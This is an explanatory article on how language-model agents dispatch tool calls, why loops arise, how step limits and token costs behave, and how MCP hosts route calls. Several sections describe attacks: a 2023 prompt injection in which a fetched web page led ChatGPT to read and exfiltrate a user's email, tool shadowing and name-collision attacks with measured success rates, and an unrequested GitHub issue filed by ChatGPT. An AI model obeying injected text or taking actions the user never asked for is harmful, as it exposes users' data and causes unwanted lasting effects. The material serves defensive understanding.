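# Tool dispatch in language-model agents: unintended execution paths and feedback loops

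## How a tool is registered, called and answered

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up a price, send an email or delete a file. A language-model agent can do these things because a second program, the harness, runs the model repeatedly. The harness sends the model a prompt, looks in the response for instructions in an agreed format, carries them out, and adds the outcome to the text the model reads next. Each operation the model can request this way is a tool. Coding assistants and many research and customer-service systems work this way.

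Tool dispatch is the step in which the harness matches a tool's name to a piece of code and runs it. In a conventional program, a developer specifies which function calls which, but in an agent the model's output determines the order while the program is running. The agent can therefore carry out sequences of actions that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody anticipated. Some of these sequences form loops, and some of those loops have no reliable way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can lead to runaway costs, a service too busy to respond to other users, and repeated side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent such as a payment or a deleted file.

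### One question, two tools

TanStack's *Agentic Cycle*, a documentation page for an open-source web library, describes a small agent that answers a question about what to wear in San Francisco today. The agent has two tools. `get_weather` takes a city and returns a temperature and a description of the sky, and `get_clothing_advice` takes those two values and returns a recommendation.

To register a tool, the developer supplies a definition and a handler. The handler is the code that does the work. The definition is what the model sees: a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. In the format that OpenAI uses, the weather tool's definition looks roughly like this:

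```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

An agent's registry is the set of tool definitions available to it at a given moment. These definitions can come from different developers, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024, lets separate servers supply tools to the same agent.

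Definitions reach the model as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template that the company's servers use to build a system prompt from the definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions. The system prompt is the block of instructions at the start of the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. OpenAI does much the same, according to its *Function calling*, and bills the definitions as input tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers charge for. The model never receives the handler and picks a tool by its name and description, so text that looks like documentation affects what the program does. Aalto University's course chapter *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* contrasts the vague name `query_data` with `count_issues_by_status`.

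The harness now sends its first request, containing both definitions and the user's question. The model's response contains no answer yet, only this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"city\": \"San Francisco\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the world at this point. The model has produced a name and some arguments, and the arguments are a string that the harness still has to parse. Together AI, a company that hosts models, advises developers to check them too, because models sometimes invent fields or use the wrong type. The dispatcher, which is the part of the harness that turns names into running code, finds the handler registered as `get_weather` and runs it. The harness then appends the tool result to the context under the identifier of the call that it answers:

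```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "{\"temperature\": 62, \"conditions\": \"cloudy\"}"
}
```

The harness sends a second request containing the definitions, the question, the call and the result. This time the model calls `get_clothing_advice` with a temperature of 62 and the word "cloudy". The handler returns advice to wear a light jacket, and the harness appends it and sends a third request. The model responds with a sentence for the user and no tool call, so the harness shows the sentence and stops. The exchange took three turns, where a turn is one model response together with the tool calls it requests.

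Look at how the temperature got from the first tool to the second. No line of the developer's code passes it along. The model read 62 in one result and wrote 62 in the next call. Reduced to a skeleton in Python, the harness is about this long:

```python
handlers = {"get_weather": get_weather,
            "get_clothing_advice": get_clothing_advice}

while True:
    response = call_model(definitions, context)
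    context += response
    calls = find_tool_calls(response)
    if not calls:
        break
    for call in calls:
        handler = handlers.get(call.name)
        if handler:
            result = handler(**parse(call.arguments))
        else:
            result = "Error: unknown tool"
        context.append(tool_result(call.call_id, result))
```

A production harness adds permissions, logging and a lot of error handling, but Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same basic loop, which repeats as long as the stop reason in the model's response is a tool request.

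### What the model decides and what the harness decides

The model chooses whether to call a tool, which tool to call and with what arguments, how many calls to request at once, and when to give a final answer instead. The harness controls everything else, including which tool definitions the model receives, whether a requested call runs, what text is returned as the result, and whether the model gets another turn. Together AI summarizes this division as "A tool request is not authorization." The harness can block a requested call or hold it until a person approves it.

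Some providers run part of this process on their own servers. When a developer enables Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run the searches and feed the results back to the model, possibly several times, before the developer's program receives anything. If the model reaches the iteration limit for this inner loop, the response arrives marked as paused, and the developer's program can send the conversation back to let the work continue. The limit applies only within a single request, so a program that automatically continues after every pause needs its own limit on how many times it does so.

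**Parallel calls.** One response can contain several tool calls. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the harness run them at once, in sequence, or in some mixture, but requires a result for every call. If a harness skips the third call because the second failed, it must still return an error under the third call's identifier, with a short explanation. In May 2025, Ding, Zhu and Liu reported in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* that models typically returned one call per request, which they considered inefficient. Anthropic's models since Claude 4 make parallel calls by default where a request benefits from them. In the weather agent, a model that requested both tools in its first response would have to guess the temperature. If one call in a batch fails because another had not finished, Anthropic expects the model to issue it again on the next turn,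 a repeat that the developer did not program.

**Forced tool choice.** By default, the model may answer with or without a tool, but a developer can override this. In OpenAI's API, whose options are typical, `required` makes the model call at least one tool, naming a function makes it call exactly that one, and `none` prevents calls. On models that allow forcing, Anthropic writes the opening of the model's response so that it can only continue as a tool call. Its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, do not support forcing. A harness that sends `required` with every request will never reach the `break` in the skeleton's `if not calls: break` line, even when the task is finished. Sending `none` with the last request of a run is useful for getting a text answer from what the agent has gathered.

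**Error results.** A failed handler need not end the run. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness returns the error message as the tool result with an `is_error` flag, and the model reads it like any other result. Strands Agents, an open-source framework, also returns errors as results, because an exception would end the loop and an error result lets the model try something else. OpenAI's sample dispatcher raises an exception when it meets an unknown tool name. Both approaches are defensible, but returning an error extends the execution path by at least one more turn, quite possibly with the same call again. Anthropic says that Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user, but this describes how the model tends to behave, and the harness does not count retries.

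### Why each registration adds paths

A dispatch path is a sequence of tool calls that can occur at run time, whether or not a developer planned it. The weather agent's developer planned one path, from `get_weather` to `get_clothing_advice`, but two tools allow four ordered pairs of successive calls. The model could also call `get_weather` twice in a row, say for different cities, call `get_clothing_advice` twice in a row, or call `get_weather` after `get_clothing_advice`.

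*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's input as three parts: a system prompt joined to the list of tools, the user's query, and the sequence of results so far. Every tool stays on the list after each call. The last result may make some choices more likely than others, but it removes none of them. With n tools, any tool can therefore follow any tool, including itself, which gives n² ordered pairs of consecutive calls. Adding a tool raises the count to (n + 1)², an increase of 2n + 1, because the new tool can follow each of the n old ones, each old one can follow it, and it can follow itself.

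OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions available, for accuracy. With n tools, there are n^k possible sequences of k calls, so 20 tools allow 400 sequences of two calls and 3.2 million sequences of five. A twenty-first tool adds 41 sequences of two calls and far more sequences of five.

These counts include every pair of calls that could happen, and most never will. A model asked about jackets has no reason to fetch clothing advice before it knows the weather. A pair becomes a practical concern when the first tool's result gives the model a reason, good or bad, to call the second. An attacker can supply that reason. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which one tool's response contains a notice that another tool has replaced it, which leads the model to call the other tool. This works without any code connecting the two tools, as long as both are registered.

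The count can also understate what an agent can do. Anthropic advises developers to merge closely related tools, such as those that create, review and merge a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), into a single tool with an `action` argument. This makes the model's choice easier and reduces n from three to one, but the agent can still do everything it could before. A tool that runs shell commands also counts as one tool. By contrast, OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting lowers n for a request by limiting which tools the model can call, although all the definitions stay in the context.

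None of the pairs appears as a call in the source code. A single line in the skeleton, `handler(**parse(call.arguments))`, runs every tool in any order, so a search for places where the weather function calls the clothing function finds nothing. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem in real projects, where a developer may register a tool in one file and a dispatcher may invoke it from another. They say that general-purpose code analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep, which look for patterns in source code, do not model tool dispatch.

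### Loops that should be there, and what ends them

An agent is supposed to loop. In Together AI's example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing test reads two files, runs the test, edits the code, and runs the test again. The second run returns to a tool the agent has already used, so the path contains a cycle. This cycle is useful because the second run checks whether the edit worked.

Together AI also describes an unwanted cycle in which a search tool returns something vague, the model searches again with slightly different words, and the tool returns something equally vague. In a log of tool names, this looks just like the first kind of cycle, because the same tool appears over and over. But the test run after an edit can give the agent new information, while the tenth vague search probably cannot. Together AI recommends having the tool state plainly that it found no results matching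 the query, so that the model has something to act on.

Hou and colleagues check whether anything is sure to end a cycle, which is easier to judge from the code than whether the cycle is making progress. For that reason, they leave cases of pure lack of progress out of their analysis. The skeleton's `break` ends the cycle on most runs, but it fires only when the model produces a response without a tool call. A confusing result, a misleading document or a bad tendency in the model can postpone that response indefinitely. Hou and colleagues write that an exit of this sort "is not a deterministic bound".

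A bound is a limit on turns, calls, time or money that ends a cycle regardless of what the model or a tool produces. Changing `while True` to `for turn in range(5)` would limit the skeleton to five turns, which is TanStack's default. If a run reaches that limit before the model has processed the latest tool results, TanStack sets a `loopStopped` flag so that the program can tell an interrupted task from a completed one. The harness needs such a signal because a run that hit its limit may already have changed things outside the agent without finishing the task.

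The effect of a limit depends on what it counts. TanStack's limit counts turns, and a single turn can contain any number of parallel calls, so an agent allowed five turns might still send fifty emails. The library has no built-in cap on calls, though its documentation includes code for one. Strands Agents lets a developer limit turns or tokens but checks only between turns, so a long response can exceed the token budget, and tools the model has already requested finish running before the check. Its counters also reset to zero on each invocation, so an outer program that keeps invoking the agent gives it a new allowance each time. The limit has to cover the path that repeats. For example, a cap on retries inside one handler does not stop the model from calling that handler again.

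### What repetition costs

Model services are mostly stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend the history every time. Ding and colleagues give the length of the Nth request as the combined length of the system prompt, all earlier inputs and outputs, and the newest input. The system prompt includes the tool definitions.

Suppose the first request has P tokens and each step adds s tokens, made up of the model's call and the tool's result. The second request then has P + s tokens, the third P + 2s, and the nth P + (n − 1)s. Adding up n requests gives the total input that the model reads:

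nP + s · n(n − 1)/2

Each request is a little longer than the one before it, but the sum grows with the square of the number of calls. With P = 3,000 and s = 500, the model reads 52,500 tokens over ten calls and 2,775,000 over a hundred, about 53 times as many. For these values, the two parts of the sum are equal at thirteen calls, at 39,000 tokens each, and from the fourteenth call on, the resent history is larger. Registering another tool with a definition of d tokens raises P by d, which adds nd tokens over the run even if the model never calls the tool.

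Measurements show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues recorded the traffic of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, on tasks that used MCP tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read an average of 27,268 tokens per request and wrote 271. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) compares 153,951 model calls from six people's everyday use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with a separate collection from another institution. In the second collection, the median step carried 126,180 tokens of history that the provider had already processed and 857 new tokens. The paper also reports that one user instruction led to three to five model calls at the median, 27 to 34 at the 90th percentile, and 87 to 103 at the 99th. A run of a hundred calls is therefore unusual, but not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

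Providers soften the bill with prompt caching. The provider saves its intermediate computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* prices ordinary input for Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, text newly written to the cache at $5, and text read from it at $0.20. Applied to the example, and assuming that every request finds the whole earlier history in the cache, those prices give the following input costs:

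| Model calls | Input tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | $0.08 | $0.03 |
| 10 | 52,500 | $0.21 | $0.05 |
| 30 | 307,500 | $1.23 | $0.15 |
| 100 | 2,775,000 | $11.10 | $0.81 |

Caching lowers the price of input tokens but doesn't change the total, which Anthropic defines as cache reads plus cache writes plus uncached tokens. Even with caching, cost grows faster than the number of calls, and going from ten calls to a hundred multiplies it by about 17. Each call in a runaway agent's loop therefore costs less than it would without caching, but still more than the call before it.

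The discount is also easy to lose. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, so an agent that waits longer than that for a tool may lose the discount on its whole history. Tool definitions come at the start of the prompt, and editing one invalidates everything cached after it. For models that support it, Anthropic now lets developers add a tool partway through a conversation without changing the original list. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that applications that rearrange their context at every turn reuse at most 1 percent of it.

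The formula assumes equal steps and an untrimmed history, but real runs vary a lot. *TokenCast* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which one run of a task used up to thirty times as many tokens as another run of the same task. A model can also accept only a limited amount of text, and Strands Agents notes that an agent whose history exceeds this limit cannot continue. An unbounded loop may therefore end when it reaches the limit, after the model has read a very large number of tokens. Harnesses increasingly avoid this by context compression, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. The system in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) goes further and builds a fresh prompt for each step, with a short fixed-length record of every earlier step. This slows the growth of each request considerably, but it also lets a looping agent run for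 longer before it reaches the limit, so a harness that relied on the limit to stop loops needs an explicit bound instead.

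## 2022 to 2024: function calling, early runaway agents and the first step limits

Before model providers offered a standard format for tool calls, researchers had models write their calls as ordinary text and wrote programs to extract them. Some of these early agents repeated themselves, so the researchers capped the number of steps. This was sensible for their systems because the tools mostly looked things up, and a stuck agent wasted little more than computing time.

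### Getting actions out of text

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with handwritten worked examples. It used six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of claims to verify. Each example showed a thought, then an action, then the resulting observation, and the model continued in the same style. Whenever it wrote an action, the surrounding program carried it out, added the observation to the text and let the model go on.

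The model had three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. The method enlarges the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L, called a thought, changes the context but has no effect outside it and returns no observation.

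Yao and colleagues found that the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They labelled a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47 percent to reasoning errors, compared with 16 percent for a version that reasoned without tools. That category includes other mistakes besides repetition, so the share due to loops alone is unknown. They suspected that the loops were caused by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

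ReAct stopped runs after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84 percent of the runs that reached a correct answer on HotpotQA, and 1.33 percent on FEVER, used all the allowed steps.

When a ReAct run reached the step cap, the program sampled 21 chains of reasoning without tools and took the majority answer. This combination answered 35.1 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 27.4 percent for ReAct alone and 33.4 percent for the majority vote alone.

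*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The trained model writes calls in the middle of a sentence. For example, after writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, it adds `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and an arrow. At the arrow, the program pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts 0.29. The model then continues the sentence with "29%".

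To make the training data, Schick and colleagues had the model propose calls at many points in existing texts, ran them all, and kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the following words when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the same measure with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The weights fall to zero after five tokens, so a call passes only if it helps the model predict the next few words. The test covers one call at a time and does not count any benefit from leading to another call.

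Toolformer (2023) made its trained model readier to call tools by starting a call whenever the opening mark was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. It also allowed at most one call per input, so that the model would not get stuck calling tools without producing any output. This limit is about the strictest possible, and it rules out every cycle as well as every task that needs two lookups.

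Neither system could do much harm while it looped. Yao and colleagues deliberately limited their agent to Wikipedia and a simulated shop where it could not make real purchases, and warned that connecting a model to a wider environment could be dangerous.

### What changed in June 2023

Models often fail to follow text conventions for calling tools. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models as agents in eight environments, using prompts that asked for a thought and an action in a set format. In the database environment, where the harness was strict and allowed no retry, 53.3 percent of runs ended because the model did not follow the format. Even GPT-4 made this mistake. When asked to change a team's capacity, it explained how the SQL statement `UPDATE` works and said it would run the operation, but it left out the required label, so the program ran nothing.

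On 13 June 2023, OpenAI replaced such conventions with a data format for two of its models. In the format, introduced in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a developer describes functions in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields and types in data. OpenAI had trained the models to detect when a function was needed and to respond with arguments that fit its description. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the launch, the programmer Simon Willison called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

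Function calling kept the same loop but changed which paths an agent could take. Developers no longer had to write example transcripts for each new tool, so tools became easy to add. The kinds of tools also changed. OpenAI's first example was `send_email`, whose effects outlast the run, while repeating a Wikipedia search has no lasting effect.

A ReAct agent finished by taking an action, `finish[answer]`, whereas an agent with function calling finishes by responding without calling a function. The release that introduced function calling also let developers require a call to a specific function.

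### Agents that ran out of steps

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, gave a model a goal and let it choose each next step and when to stop. Auto-GPT and similar programs, such as BabyAGI and AgentGPT, drew a great deal of public attention. Users saw these agents repeatedly redo the same work, though such reports are weak evidence of how common the problem was.

In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues sorted every run by how it ended, using "Task Limit Exceeded" for runs that used up their turns or repeated themselves for many turns. This was the main reason that runs did not complete. The share of runs that ended this way ranged from none in a card game to 82.5 percent in a puzzle game where the model asks yes-or-no questions, with 8 percent in the database tasks and 67.9 percent in searches of a large knowledge graph. The share was 24.9 percent for commercial models and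 36.9 percent for open models.

Agents that reached the limit appear to have been repeating themselves, although an agent could also reach it by being slow. These runs lasted 25.5 rounds on average, against about 8 for completed runs. In more than 90 percent of them, at least two of the last ten responses were nearly identical, scoring 0.8 or more on a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The count used only the part of each run before the harness began dropping old messages, so missing history cannot explain the repetition.

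Checking ten responses instead of two helps detect loops because an agent can cycle through several states. If it enters a room, opens a drawer, closes the drawer and leaves, no response matches the one before it, and the repetition shows only when the agent enters the room again. The test is still loose, because two similar responses in ten could also come from an agent working methodically through a row of drawers. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same count for completed runs.

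GPT-3.5-turbo entered such a loop when its task was to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop in a simulated house. The soap was already on the countertop but needed washing. The model opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2 without first walking to it. The simulator replied that cabinet 1 was closed. The model apologised for the confusion, examined cabinet 1 and opened it again. By the end of the transcript, it had opened cabinet 1 five times. On the same task, the newer GPT-4 walked to each cabinet and opened it, checked the sinks and the toilet, wrongly reported that there was no soap, and then considered the countertop.

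Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model losing track of its plan, which is fair, since GPT-4 managed in the same house. But the simulator also contributed, because it returned a fact about cabinet 1 in response to a question about cabinet 2 and never indicated that the agent was in the wrong place. A clearer error message might have stopped the loop on the first pass.

Newer models still repeat themselves, as Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found with agents built on Qwen, Llama and Gemini.

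### A web page that led to a mailbox

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in the spring of 2023, let outside companies supply tools for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A user could have several plugins enabled at once, such as WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, which connected to other services, including Gmail.

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that exploited this combination (Willison, 2023, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*). WebPilot retrieved a page containing instructions aimed at the model. The model followed them and had Zapier fetch the latest emails, then called WebPilot again with a web address that carried the stolen text to the attacker. Willison called it the first working proof of concept he had seen of a plugin injection attack that stole private data.

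The page's text entered the context as a tool result, and the model treated it as a request. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its data as if it were an instruction. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, calls the resulting path cross-plugin request forgery. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate access.

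The attack took three calls, so it would have fit within ReAct's limit of seven steps. No limit high enough for normal work would have stopped it.

Zapier addressed this by requiring confirmation from the user. Embrace the Red stresses that the service must authenticate the confirmation by checking that it comes from the account holder. If clicking a link in the conversation were enough, an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to click it. OpenAI's function-calling announcement referred to a proof-of-concept exploit of this kind. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before an action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

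The attacks did not always work. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reports testing one that told ChatGPT to add an image link containing the user's message to every reply. ChatGPT refused on the grounds that this was unsafe. The article estimates that a chatbot may follow an injected instruction half the time or less, but a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can leave a page online and wait.

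Such a path could also arise without an attacker. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes how ChatGPT created an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub that the user hadn't requested. An issue is a public entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. The user had enabled both Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links, and the action seems to have been an accident. OpenAI removed Chat with Code from its store soon afterwards.

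### The limits that frameworks added

Most developers now build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop, and the main frameworks put a step limit in that loop. The OpenAI Agents SDK, the newest of the four below, was released in 2025 and also has a limit. The frameworks differ in what they count as a step and in what happens when the limit is reached.

| Setting | What it counts | At the limit |
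|---|---|---|
| LangChain `max_iterations` | Rounds of choosing and running an action | The loop stops and normally returns a notice that it hit the limit |
| LangGraph `recursion_limit` | Steps through a graph of operations | The framework raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `max_turns` | Model responses, each with its tool calls | The framework raises `MaxTurnsExceeded` |
| CrewAI `max_iter` | One agent's rounds of work on a task | The agent must give its best answer so far |

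The same step limit allows different amounts of work in different frameworks. In a simple LangGraph agent, the model's response is one step and the tool run that follows is another, so a limit of 20 allows about ten rounds. In the Agents SDK, a limit of 20 turns allows 20 model responses. LangGraph's term "recursion" can also mislead, because the count goes up even when no function calls itself.

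An error forces the program that started the agent to handle an unfinished run, while CrewAI's final answer can look just like the answer of an agent that completed its task. A user may want such an answer from a research assistant, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a payment went through.

Developers can change these limits or, in some cases, remove them. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain warns of infinite loops if a developer disables its cap. They also note that developers omit limits or put them outside the repeating path.

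*PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, gives examples of the limits in use. It kept each agent's own loop and listed its stopping rules. Hermes had a limit of 50 iterations, nanobot had a limit of 30, and ZeroClaw had a recursion limit of 100, each with a timeout of 300 seconds. Agent-Zero had a timeout of 1,200 seconds and no listed step limit. The benchmark added an outer limit of 25 turns, but each agent ran its whole loop within a single turn, so Hermes could go through 25 × 50 = 1,250 iterations if the timeouts allowed it. Some agents also retried failed requests to the model, with up to three attempts for Hermes, so there can be more requests than iterations.

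### When the model may not finish

A developer can also cause a loop by accident, by forcing a tool call on every turn. For example, a developer might force a call to `get_weather` because the weather agent sometimes guesses the temperature. The first request works as intended, but on the second the model has to call `get_weather` again, even though the context already contains everything it needs to answer. The loop would continue until the step limit, even with a more capable model.

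An agent that finishes by calling a tool can avoid this. Agent-Zero ends its work with a `response` tool, and the agents in *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, call `finish_task`. Like ReAct's `finish[answer]`, these tools let an agent stop even when every turn must contain a call, unless the setting names a different tool.

The OpenAI Agents SDK deals with the problem by resetting the setting after a tool call. The developer gets the one forced call, and on the next turn the model can make another call or answer. The reset removes this cause of looping, but the model can still choose `get_weather` again, so the turn limit is still necessary.

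### Where the step limit fell short

All these settings were based on the belief that a step limit was enough to keep an agent from staying stuck for long. ReAct's figures supported this for short lookups but did not apply to other work. Some tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated house from the soap example, take even an expert program more than 50 steps, so a cap of seven would end runs that were going well. A cap high enough for those tasks lets a stuck agent open the same cabinet dozens of times.

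A step count also cannot distinguish useful repetition from unproductive repetition. On one AgentBench database task, Claude 2 sent a query that failed because a column name contained spaces. It corrected the column name, but the query failed again because the table name also contained spaces. The third version worked. A limit of two attempts would have stopped the agent even though it was correcting its query after each error.

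Recent benchmarks record more than the step count, which doesn't show why a run hit its limit. *WorldBench* caps runs at 30 steps but separately marks an agent as stuck after five identical actions in a row. This distinguishes some loops from slow progress, but it would have missed most of gpt-3.5-turbo's trouble in the house, where the model cycled through four different actions: opening cabinet 1, closing it, examining cabinet 2 and examining cabinet 1. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends combining a budget ceiling with a detector for lack of progress, using separate names for runs that succeed, stall or exhaust their budget, and never counting an exhausted budget as success.

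These labels do not undo actions the agent has already taken. If an agent reaches its limit after filing a GitHub issue or sending an email, restarting the task may file the issue or send the email again. The accidental GitHub issue took only one call, so even Toolformer's limit of one call per input would have allowed it.

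## From November 2024: shared tool registries and calls that reach the wrong tool

ChatGPT plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. MCP lets any application that supports the standard use tools from any server that does. The application, which the standard calls the host, contains the harness. Examples include the code editor Cursor and the desktop version of Claude. Anyone can write a server and advertise it in a public directory. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six such directories in the summer of 2025.

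Third parties write the tool definitions, users choose which servers to connect, and the host combines the definitions into one registry. The people who build a host may therefore never see the definitions its model reads, and a tool name in the model's output can match code on more than one server.

### From a server's list to a call

**Listing.** The host sends each server a `tools/list` request. In the sample reply in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the entry for a weather tool has a name, a title, a description, an argument schema and an icon, but no field for the server that supplies the tool. The host can tell which server that is from the connection that carried the reply, but it has to record this itself.

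The host merges the tools from every server with its own built-in tools and sends the combined list to the model. If two servers both offer a tool called `search` and the host stores only the tool names, it can't tell the two apart.

**Selection.** The model chooses a tool from text that the servers' authors wrote, and nothing in that text proves who published the tool.

**Call.** The host looks up the name, picks a connection and sends a message like this one:

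```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

The message doesn't name a server, because each connection goes to only one server. If the host picks the wrong connection and the server at the other end has a tool with the same name, that server runs its tool and returns a normal result, with no error. The model then treats the result as if it came from the tool it chose.

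A few lines of code are enough to cause this:

```python
routes = {}
for server in servers:
    for tool in list_tools(server):
        routes[tool.name] = server
```

If two servers offer `send_email`, the route stored second overwrites the first, and every `send_email` call goes to the later server. Storing each route under the server's identifier and the tool's name together would keep the two tools distinct, as long as the names shown to the model also differ.

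### Two tools called send_email

Li and Gao tested four hosts for this fault: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They ran each experiment five times with every pairing of host and model, and compared the model's output with the tool the host ran. Only Cursor ran the wrong tool.

In the run they published, Cursor was connected to two servers, `email-mcp-server` and `mcp-tools`. Both had a tool called `send_email`, but the two tools returned different messages, so the result would show which one had run. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name and gave the model this list:

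1. `mcp_email-mcp-server_send_email`
2. `mcp_mcp-tools_send_email`

The user asked the model to email the text "hola" to a Gmail address. The model called the second tool with the right address and text, but the call returned the first tool's message.

Cursor showed the prefixes to the model but ignored them when it made the call, so it ran whichever tool came first in the list, regardless of which one the model had chosen. The list followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file, so swapping two entries could change which server sent the email.

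The model had already made the right choice, so a more capable model would not have fixed this. A log of the model's output would look correct, and a confirmation prompt based on that output would show the user the wrong server.

An attacker's server can receive calls meant for another server only if it comes first in the file, so users who add new servers at the bottom get some protection by accident. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. That label describes the cause well enough, but an email sent through the wrong service is still exposed to that service.

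Some tool descriptions make a collision more likely. Li and Gao found a `list_emails` tool whose description includes an instruction to use `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards. The tool's author presumably meant a tool on the same server, but the description gives only its name, which another server could also use. Five of the servers they examined had descriptions that referred to other tools this way.

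The fix is to keep each tool linked to its server from listing to call. When the host builds the registry, it can store a table that maps each name shown to the model to one connection and one original tool name. This is safer than splitting the prefixed name later to identify the server. If a host joins names with underscores, the tool `archive_search` on a server called `mail` becomes `mail_archive_search`, and so does the tool `search` on a server called `mail_archive`. While building the table, the host can detect the clash and rename one of the tools before the model sees either.

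Directories that index tools from many servers need the same information. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, would record each tool's server, package version and content digest, so that the index would not merge two tools just because their names match.

### Names and descriptions that attract calls

Even with a correct dispatcher, the model may choose the wrong tool. In shadowing, a server registers a tool that resembles a trusted one, so that the model calls the imitation instead. For example, a server might offer its own `read_file` to a host that already has a built-in tool with that name. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that different studies use "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for similar ideas.

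Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested which features of a rival tool make models call it. Their legitimate server had one tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and stores it at a destination. The attacker's server also had one tool, and the researchers varied its name, description and argument schema. In each condition, they gave each of five models ten wordings of the same request, five times each, for 50 trials per model. The table shows how often each model called the attacker's tool in six of the twelve conditions.

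| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description and arguments | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Same name and description, unrelated arguments | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, unrelated description, matching arguments | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Same name and description, matching arguments | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
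| Different name, same description, matching arguments | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different name, description claiming approval, matching arguments | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

A shared name by itself almost never led a model to call the attacker's tool. The tool's arguments made the largest difference. With the name and description both copied, no model called the attacker's tool when its arguments were unrelated to the task. When the arguments matched the task, three models called it in all 50 trials, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

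In the condition with the 100 percent figures, the two tools have the same name and description and accept the same arguments, so the model has little basis for preferring either. The calls still reached the wrong server, but the consistent choice may reflect the order of the list or how the client handles duplicate names as much as any judgement by the model.

In the last row of the table, the attacker's tool has a different name, and its description calls it something like enterprise-approved or officially verified. An honest copy of the description misled only DeepSeek V3, while the claim of approval misled four models at least some of the time. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated this condition with five unrelated names, and GPT-5.4's average rose to 25 percent, ranging from zero for one name to a much higher rate for another. GPT-5.4's 4 percent in the table therefore depends heavily on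 the tool's name.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user what to do when the tools were hard to distinguish, including in 94 percent of trials with the closest copy. Anbiaee and colleagues count this as a failure to identify the provider, but it is probably the best response when a user is there to answer. Asking helps less if the agent is running unattended, or if the question omits which server each tool comes from.

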